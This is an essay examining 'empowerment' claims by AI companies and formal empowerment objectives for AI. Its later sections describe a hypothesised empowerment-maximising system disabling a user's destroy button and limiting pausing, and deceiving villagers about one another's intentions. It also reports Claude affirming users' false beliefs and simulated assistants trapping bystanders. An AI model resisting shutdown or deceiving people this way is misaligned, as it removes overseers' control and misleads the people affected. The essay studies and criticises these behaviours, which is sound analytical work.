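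A company's motives matter most when its users want something that would cost it money. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted the words in Zuckerberg's 2026 essay and found "balance of power" 23 times and "advertising" not once, although Meta had earned 59 billion dollars from advertising in a single quarter. The most serious worry in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* is that an agent with access to people's health, finances and relationships could harvest their data and make them dependent. Zuckerberg's answer is a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users tell their agents. He also defines a well-aligned agent as one that shares its user's goals, not Meta's. By that definition, an agent should help a user who wants to spend less time on Instagram, but Meta would lose a lot of money if millions of people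 asked for that help. Meta would show whether it put empowerment first by whether its agents still helped them.

If AI companies are promising to help people do things, they are keeping that promise for many users. A woman who learns to read a contract or build a website has gained what Rowlands calls "power to", and that gain is real even though a company profits from it. The promise is much harder to keep if empowerment means a better balance of power.

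### When everyone has a lawyer

Zuckerberg defends wide access by arguing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today because rich people would no longer have better lawyers. PPC Land objects that he leaves out the possibility that everyone has access but some people have much more of it. Meta plans a free version and an auction for people who want to buy more computing power.

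An invented example shows why the difference matters. A tenant and her landlord are in court, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal effort. She can manage 1 unit of effort and he can pay for 4, so she has a 20 per cent chance. If each of them then gets a free AI lawyer that adds 10 units of effort, she has 11 units to his 14, and her chance rises to 44 per cent.

But the landlord can pay for more. If his AI lawyer does seven times as much work as hers, the ratio OpenAI reports between power users and typical users, he has 74 units to her 11. Her chance of avoiding eviction falls to 13 per cent, even though she has a much better lawyer than before.

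Zuckerberg could reply that a case needs only so much legal work. Once a lawyer has found every relevant fact and precedent in an ordinary eviction, more computing power adds little, and a free version may be good enough. This seems plausible for small disputes, but less so for lobbying or a long commercial lawsuit, where a richer side can nearly always find more to do.

### When users hand over their judgment

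Some of the best evidence on whether chatbots empower their users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarize the conversations.

They counted a person as disempowered if she came to hold false beliefs, made value judgments that were not really her own, or acted against her values. Since they could rarely see what people did afterwards, they mostly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to this. In Anthropic's summary of the results, the severe cases were rare:

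| What Claude might distort | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Claude confirms that a user's family and colleagues are conspiring against him |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | A user relies on Claude to decide whether her partner is a bad person |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude writes a user's romantic messages, down to the emojis and how long to wait |

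Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

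Claude seldom pushed people into this. They asked what to do, or whether they were right, and Claude told them. A few later wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also studied another sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or scripts, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. A company that measured empowerment by user satisfaction would therefore count some of its most disempowering conversations as empowering.

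This could do more damage if companies trained their models to earn high ratings. The researchers tested a preference model, which companies use during training to score a chatbot's answers, on 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. So on this test, Anthropic's training did not seem to encourage the problem or do much to prevent it. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

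Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about its own product. The study covers only Claude, and it found no sign of trouble in the great majority of conversations. It does not measure how much users gained from those conversations, so it can't show whether Claude empowers people on balance.

Sharma and colleagues also define empowerment much more narrowly than the activists did. They hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, Elsa, the Honduran woman whose husband would not let her lead study sessions, might count as empowered, because she knew what would happen if she defied him and chose to avoid it. The researchers used this definition partly because they could study only one conversation at a time. They acknowledge that people could also lose power in a more lasting way,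 by losing influence over the economy and the state.

### Being able to do more and mattering less

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both worked on the Claude study, had already co-written a paper on how that might happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies serve people. One is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other, which the paper treats as more important, is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, buy goods and serve in armies. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

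If AI takes over the work, most of the money now paid in wages stops going to workers, and a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits. Its rulers may then have less reason to listen to citizens, because they no longer need their taxes, as some oil states already show. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. People also can't easily use one institution to restrain another. Companies could use their profits to influence the law, and a government that handed out the wealth from AI would gain new power over the people who depended on it.

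Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer early in this process. A warehouse worker might have a free AI agent that writes excellent letters to her employer. But once machines can do her job, he has less reason to read them, and a threat to strike no longer worries him. She can do more than before, but she has less power over him. Figures on access, income or satisfaction could all improve while she lost that power.

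Zuckerberg shares some of this concern. In 2025 he criticized rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". Kulveit and colleagues suggest something like his remedy, giving people AI delegates to represent their interests, but they do not expect any single measure to be enough and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

Zuckerberg is more hopeful because he expects AI to create new work. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. PPC Land gives a counterexample from Meta itself, whose automated advertising system does work that human media buyers used to do. By mid-2026, the system was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year.

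The argument about gradual disempowerment is a forecast with some uncertain steps. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The political step seems weaker to me than the technical one, if only because oil states differ from established democracies in many ways.

 Voters who saw their influence shrinking might also act while they still had it.

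Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, replied to Zuckerberg that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and Aguirre asked how anyone could expect to control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favours tools that people can control. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are valuable, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

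Zuckerberg acknowledges the danger of losing control. He accepts that an AI system working to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware and could then outweigh everyone else combined, so he wants people to direct the large majority of the world's AI. But if labs gave 90 per cent of computing power to people's own agents and 10 per cent to a self-improving system, and only that system became 100 times as efficient, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 units of computing power to the agents' 90. People would then direct only about 8 per cent of the total. The plan works only if labs quickly pass each improvement on to users, and the labs would decide whether to do so.

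### "Social empowerment" at the India summit

Governments and development agencies have begun to use "empowerment" much as the companies do. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit in the Global South. One of its seven working groups was called "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the final declaration, the heading became "Access for Social Empowerment" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

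Under that heading, the signatories say that AI can help people get knowledge, services and opportunities, and take a greater part in social and economic life. They recognize the value of working together to spread the use of AI, and note a voluntary platform for sharing what works. They do not mention anyone who holds power over the people they hope to empower. This may be why 90 countries, including the United States, China and Iran, could endorse the statement. The European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development also endorsed it.

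The Indian government gives more concrete examples. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about a government payment scheme in 11 languages. It handles over 20,000 questions a day and has answered more than 9.5 million. A farmer who can't read, or doesn't speak the language of the local office, may no longer need a middleman to find out what the government owes him. That is a gain, and information was the first of the four things Narayan thought poor people needed. But these figures don't show whether farmers with missing payments received them, or whether any official had to explain the delay.

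At the summit, the government and UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, launched a collection of AI projects for women. They received 235 submissions from more than 50 countries, according to UN Women's *Real-World Impact of AI and Gender Empowerment* (2026). UN Women's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of AI in Gender Empowerment* (2026) presents 23 of the projects. Unlike most of the companies' statements, it names women's exclusion from "decision-making spaces" as one of the problems. It also calls for "scalable solutions", a description that would have fitted Mahila Samakhya badly because each of its women's groups chose its own goals.

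Several writers have compared AI with earlier enthusiasms in development. Fairless, in a newsletter, places it among a series of overpromised ideas that includes microfinance. A writer for Scroll.in, an Indian news site, argues that India's talk of AI for farming, health and schools leaves out political economy and helps to justify other aims, such as turning new internet users into a market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to hype about AI's "impact" but thinks many of the values behind it are worth defending, much as Cornwall and Brock refused to give up on "empowerment". None of these writers traces the history of the word "empowerment", so the parallel between AI companies and development agencies is an inference. It is also imperfect, because the agencies took up a word that poor women's movements already used, while no comparable movement of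 AI users had given it a meaning for the companies to change.

ICTworks, a site about technology in development, criticizes a study from Bengaluru that describes a digital literacy project for women as "AI empowerment", although the women were not using anything they would recognize as AI. The site says this happens because donors fund whatever carries the label, and Batliwala said the same about "empowerment" in the 1990s.

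There is little evidence yet on which AI projects deserve the money. Dean Karlan, who helped sum up the six microcredit trials, told a seminar at the summit that there was "more hype" than evidence that AI tools have an impact, according to Devex, a news site about aid. The Bengaluru study did find that the women it followed kept using digital tools when an NGO they trusted trained them over a long period alongside other women, and stopped when the training was a single session.

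## Human empowerment as an objective for AI systems

AI companies promise to empower people, but they train their models partly on what users like, and users sometimes like being told what to think. Some researchers want AI systems to pursue human empowerment directly, by raising a numerical measure of it. They therefore have to define empowerment exactly, which development agencies seldom did. The oldest definition measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. A newer one measures how many goals a person could reach, and gives the most weight to people who can reach the fewest. It addresses several of the activists' complaints, but it gives a woman who is free the same score as one whose husband could stop her from pursuing her goals but doesn't.

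### Bits of influence

The first definition comes from research on artificial creatures. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one general measure of how good a situation is, so that designers would not have to invent a new one for every robot or simulated animal. They argued that sugar helps a bacterium, high rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each gives more options. The theory applies even if no one else holds power over the agent.

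They defined an agent's empowerment as the most information its next few actions can carry about what its sensors later register. In symbols, it is the maximum of I(A; S) over every possible way of choosing the actions, where A is the sequence of actions, S is the state of the sensors afterwards, and I (the mutual information) is how much one learns about A by seeing S. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

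Suppose a woman faces four buttons, each of which opens a different room. Anyone who sees which room is open can tell which button she pressed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two buttons open the same room, only three outcomes are possible, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If each button opened a room at random, she would have zero bits, because her choice would not affect which room opened.

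The result is the same whether or not she wants to enter any of the rooms. Klyubin and his co-authors accept this, and imagine a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it can see. The flash counts toward the creature's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

### An assistant that need not guess

An assistant that tries to do what a user wants must first find out what that is, but people's goals change and are easy to misread. An assistant that tries to increase her empowerment avoids this problem. For example, if she faces four locked rooms, it can unlock them all without knowing which one she wants to enter.

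Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that robots could follow this principle instead of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The measure is hard to compute, so later researchers approximated it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe the two main attempts. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely a person's final positions would vary if she acted at random. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate "effective" empowerment, which is the influence a person's actions have given how she actually behaves, rather than the most they could have. Both groups worked mainly with simple grids and video games.

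In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models and a realistic task, writing code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while she types routine code, since anyone could predict what comes next. An assistant should therefore write the routine parts and stop when she has a real choice to make. To train one, they used another AI model's attempts at competition problems as a stand-in for human work. They cut each program off at a random point and had a language model estimate how predictable the rest was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch that stayed predictable enough.

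Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowering one. It made shorter suggestions, and fewer of them (about 208 per person, against 333). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other assistant, and deleted less of what they accepted. In a separate test where an AI model played the programmer, the method more than doubled the share of problems the smallest assistant solved, compared with the best alternative.

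These are good results for a coding tool, and an assistant that stops at the right point is an improvement. But the results measure preference, accepted suggestions and working code. A programmer could enjoy the tool and still have no more say over what her employer asks her to build.

Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to other kinds of writing, and to agents that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. This is riskier than using it for code, where the predictable parts are usually just dull. In other settings, people may be most predictable where they have the least power. For example, an assistant trained on a wife's letters might learn that she always promises to ask her husband first, and write that promise for her.

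### When an assistant gets in someone else's way

Most of this work involved one assistant and one person. Ann Ferguson's example of the mother and her domestic worker shows why that is too simple. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude but left to future research the ways users might disempower one another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the problem in simulation.

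The experiments used small worlds of five squares by five, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a target square, scored a point and received a new target elsewhere. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One type of assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment, calculated three steps ahead. A second type inferred the user's target and helped her reach it. Neither type was rewarded or penalized for its effect on the bystander.

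Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. They tested 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when maximizing the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when inferring the user's goals |
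|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two objectives is statistically clear only in the last two rows. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user, perhaps because it treated those movements as interference. The researchers suggest that the assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do so because its calculations already assumed the bystander would move at random.

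Other harms were less direct. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the target for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not have helped the user. This last harm resembles a programme passing over the poorest women because they were never its clients.

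The percentages show how many layouts had a loss, however small, but not how large the losses were. At a rate of 27 per cent, the bystander was no worse off in most layouts than with a random assistant. The program that generated the layouts was designed to put the user where boxes could trap her, and the simulated bystanders could not learn to resist. The study therefore shows that helping one person can disempower another without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in an office or a home.

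Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy in a separate set of 110 layouts where the walkers needed a key to enter the target. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When they trained the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more targets, but the user reached fewer.

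Batliwala would have expected this, since she held that women could not gain power unless men gave some up. The researchers gave the two people equal weight but acknowledge that the theory does not determine the weights. A company that sells personal assistants has a reason to set the bystander's weight at zero, because only the user pays.

### Influence over the wrong things

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment without benefiting her, even when nobody else is around. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example similar to the earlier one of the flash in the dark.

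A person has four possible goals. An assistant can either give her a board of seven working switches but put all her goals out of reach, or disable the switches and let her reach any goal she chooses. She has three steps in both cases. With the switches, she can flip one or leave them all alone at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Without them, she can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment will therefore choose the switches.

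Measures of this kind can also miss changes in which action produces which result. If someone rewires a keypad so that each key produces another key's result, the keys still produce as many different results as before, so the measured influence stays the same. But a person using the keypad gets the wrong result every time until she learns the new layout.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure based on people's ability to reach their goals can guarantee that they keep that ability. They also propose a statistic that compares how often people get what they were trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. They say a company could calculate this from records of real use but should use it only to monitor a system, because the statistic would become unreliable if the system were trained on it.

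### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, had already developed a measure based on goals. The current version, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), draws on Amartya Sen's work on development.

The AI system starts with a model of how the world works, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how each person would behave if she had a given goal. It does not try to find out what she actually wants. It then calculates three quantities:

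- **Capability (C)** is the probability that a person would reach a particular goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay.
- **Individual power (I)** is log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum covers all the goals on her list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.
- **Aggregate power (P)** is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all the people. A higher ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with least power.

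If we ignore the discount, someone who can reach four goals for certain has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, while someone who would reach each of them only half the time has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or zero. The exponent gives more weight to goals that a person can reach reliably.

The formula for P has unusual consequences. Take two people and set ξ at 1:

| First person | Second person | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
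| 4 bits (16 sure goals) | 1 bit (2 sure goals) | 0.83 |
| 10 bits (1,024 sure goals) | 1 bit (2 sure goals) | 0.997 |
| 2 bits (4 sure goals) | 2 bits (4 sure goals) | 1 |

Raising the first person from 16 goals to 1,024 adds less than 0.17 to the total. The total stays below 1 while the second person can reach only two goals, however powerful the first becomes. Two people with four goals each produce a higher total, even though the first has lost over a thousand goals. The system would therefore take a great deal of power from a powerful person to give a weak one slightly more.

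Finally, the system combines the values of P at future moments into one long-term score that penalizes uncertainty and periods when people have little power. It favours actions that raise this score, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because its model may be wrong and the formula almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power.

### Where the formula agrees with the activists

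The sum in Heitzig and Potham's measure covers goals that a woman might have as well as those she does have, so being content with very little does not raise her score as it would on the agriculture index. If she could never own land or leave the village, her score is lower, even if she has never thought of doing either.

The measure also allows empowerment to mean taking power away from someone. One of its axioms requires the total to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. Narayan's definition for the World Bank was less clear on this point.

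The objective protects the people with the least power, but how strongly depends on ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person has one bit of power left, no gain to k others who also have one bit can make up for her losing it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, that protects her against the gains of one other person, but not two. If three women have one bit each, a system could take away the first woman's last choice, give the other two 3 bits each, and raise the total from −0.58 to −0.32. To protect her against the gains of a thousand neighbours, designers would have to set ξ at about 10. This technical-looking choice determines how many people's gains can justify leaving someone with nothing.

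Somebody must also write the list of goals. Suppose it has eight entries for meals a woman might cook and one for owning land. Being able to cook all eight meals gives her 3 bits, and owning land as well raises this only to 3.17. A list with one entry for cooking and eight for different uses of land would reverse the priorities. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such choices could distort the result, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system could exploit the choice of list to improve its score.

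Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would spare people from having an AI system study their private wishes, but nobody would ask them what they want. A list of typical human goals would probably include a decent funeral, but it might not distinguish between cremation grounds.

### A veto that nobody uses

Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to influence what other people can achieve. That ability is close to what Rowlands calls "power over", and it was the activists' main concern. An invented example shows how the formula treats this ability.

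Rekha has four possible goals: taking a job, joining a women's group, moving to her sister's town, or keeping things as they are. Her husband has the authority to forbid the first three. Her capability for each depends on what he is likely to do, so her score depends on the model's prediction of his behaviour. Again ignoring the discount, and with ζ at 2, the results are as follows:

| Her husband's veto | Her chance of reaching each of the three changes | Her power |
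|---|---|---|
| He has none | 100% | 2 bits |
| He has one, and the model predicts he will never use it | 100% | 2 bits |
| The model predicts he will use it half the time | 50% | 0.81 bits |
| The model predicts he will always use it | 0% | 0 bits |

The formula works well for the last two rows, where the system would have a reason to weaken the veto. But it gives the first two women the same score, even though one of them can take a job only because her husband doesn't mind. Elsa, in Honduras, attended her study group on the same terms. An AI system could also bring Rekha up to 2 bits by persuading her husband to be more indulgent, which would give her more choices but leave his authority over her unchanged.

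Heitzig and Potham could reply that nobody is perfectly predictable. A careful model would allow some chance that the husband will change his mind, and even a small chance lowers Rekha's score. This is fair, but it means that his authority lowers her score less as the model grows more confident that he won't. The older, information-based measure has a similar feature. According to *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, another agent lowers one's empowerment when one cannot accurately predict its behaviour. An erratic husband would lower Rekha's score more than a reliably generous one, though both could say no.

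The 2025 version of the measure offers a possible remedy. Its model predicts a person's choices by assuming that she expects the AI system to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham added this assumption to give the system a reason to make promises. Designers could treat the husband the same way and calculate Rekha's power as if he might use any authority he has. Her score would then be zero until he could no longer forbid her anything. But designers would have to decide what counts as authority. Almost anyone could physically stop a neighbour from leaving the house, and if the formula counted that, nobody would have any power.

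### Habits of deference

Rekha might also limit herself. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a model of human behaviour, a person sometimes follows habit, which reflects social norms, and otherwise pursues her goal, making some mistakes. If women in Rekha's village have learned not to ask for land, the model can include that.

The first effect of this is welcome, because the formula captures the internalized control that Rowlands described. If Rekha would not press a claim to land even if she wanted it, her capability for that goal is low, and so is her power.

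The second effect is less welcome. Suppose two sisters-in-law are each certain to reach two goals if they try, and an AI system has time to help only one of them establish a right to inherit land. If she wanted land, the first would use the right 90 per cent of the time. The second has learned to defer to her brothers and would use it 10 per cent of the time. The right would raise the first woman's power from 1 bit to 1.49, and the second woman's to only 1.01. With ξ at 1, helping the first woman would raise aggregate power about sixty times as much as helping the second. The protection for the weakest does not change this, because both women start with the same power. In practice, deference would probably have kept the second woman from reaching other goals too, and the formula would then give more weight to helping her.

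The system would do better if it could help the second woman stop deferring, as Freire's study circles tried to do. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills and share information, so it could do this if its model allows habits to change. But changing what a woman is prepared to demand is a serious intervention. The sahayoginis of Mahila Samakhya attempted it only after they had earned the women's trust.

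This approach depends heavily on an accurate model of the human. If few women in a district have ever claimed land, the system has little evidence of how a woman who wanted to claim it would act. A model that overstates her boldness would lead the system to treat a new law as enough, and one that understates it would lead the system to treat the law as nearly worthless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that their own guarantees apply to the modelled human, and to the real one only as far as the two match.

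A low estimate of someone's judgement could reduce her choices more directly. Heitzig and Potham show that their system would offer fewer options to people it predicted would make more mistakes, to avoid overwhelming them. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants. With ζ at 2, someone with a β of 3 would get 19 options, and someone with a β of 1 would get about two. This is considerate if the estimates are accurate. But a model trained on data in which poor women rarely had choices to make could treat their inexperience as bad judgement.

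### People who act together

The formula for P includes only individuals' power. Heitzig and Potham adopt this as an explicit axiom, called individualism, which makes the measure's omissions easy to see.

For example, twenty farm labourers might be able to force a landlord to pay more if they all refused to work. To calculate one labourer's chance of a higher wage, the formula averages over all the goals the other nineteen might have. With most of those goals they would not strike, so each labourer's chance is close to zero. The result could be much the same whether the other nineteen had a strong union or no means of organizing, unless the model of their behaviour included the union.

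In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to include what Rowlands calls power with, though they do not develop it further. One could give every group its own score, based on the goals its members could reach by acting together, and calculate P from the groups' scores as well. The measure would then come much closer to capturing the power the women of Nellore used to close the liquor shops. But landlords and liquor contractors can form groups too. And because twenty people can form 1,048,575 groups, a system could examine only a few, and someone would have to decide which.

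### What the system might do to stay useful

Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested their objective on real people. They worked out its consequences in small mathematical examples and made informal predictions about the rest. Some of the behaviour they expect is reassuring. The system would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, usually divide resources equally, and make binding promises that people could plan around.

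They also acknowledge less attractive consequences. While helping people, the system might gain more power than they do, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it could understand. People might come to depend on it, though designers could reduce this by making it plan for its own failure. It would also tend to follow social norms that help most people reach their goals. This is sensible for queues and traffic, but some norms that suit most people keep a minority subordinate.

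The system might also deceive people about one another. Suppose each woman in a village would picket a liquor shop only if the others did. The system could tell every woman that the rest had agreed when none of them had. If the picket succeeded, the women would have gained power by believing something false. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for leaving people with wrong beliefs about how others will behave.

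Heitzig and Potham's general defence is that such things would happen only when they increased human power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This is the paper's weakest argument, because if the formula omits something important, a higher score cannot show that nothing is wrong, just as a perfect repayment rate could not show that women controlled their loans. Elsewhere they take this problem seriously, asking for independent experts to attack the whole approach and calling for debate about it rather than immediate use.

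They predict that the system would sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. In their example, one person can have a button that pauses the system and another that destroys it, but the system decides whether the buttons work. It would usually leave the pause button on, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily, and disable the other, because destruction would end the help for good. In one simulation, the person had 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system allowed pausing only if the chance that she would press the button at any given step was below about 9 per cent. This limit falls as the system becomes more useful. By their approximation, it would be about 5 per cent if the help were worth 20 bits instead of 10.

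The formula counts the ability to destroy the system as a form of human power. In this example, that ability is worth one bit, the same as the ability to pause the system, while the system's help is worth ten. A woman who lost the destroy button but kept the help would therefore score higher than a woman who used the button, even if the first woman had wanted to use it.
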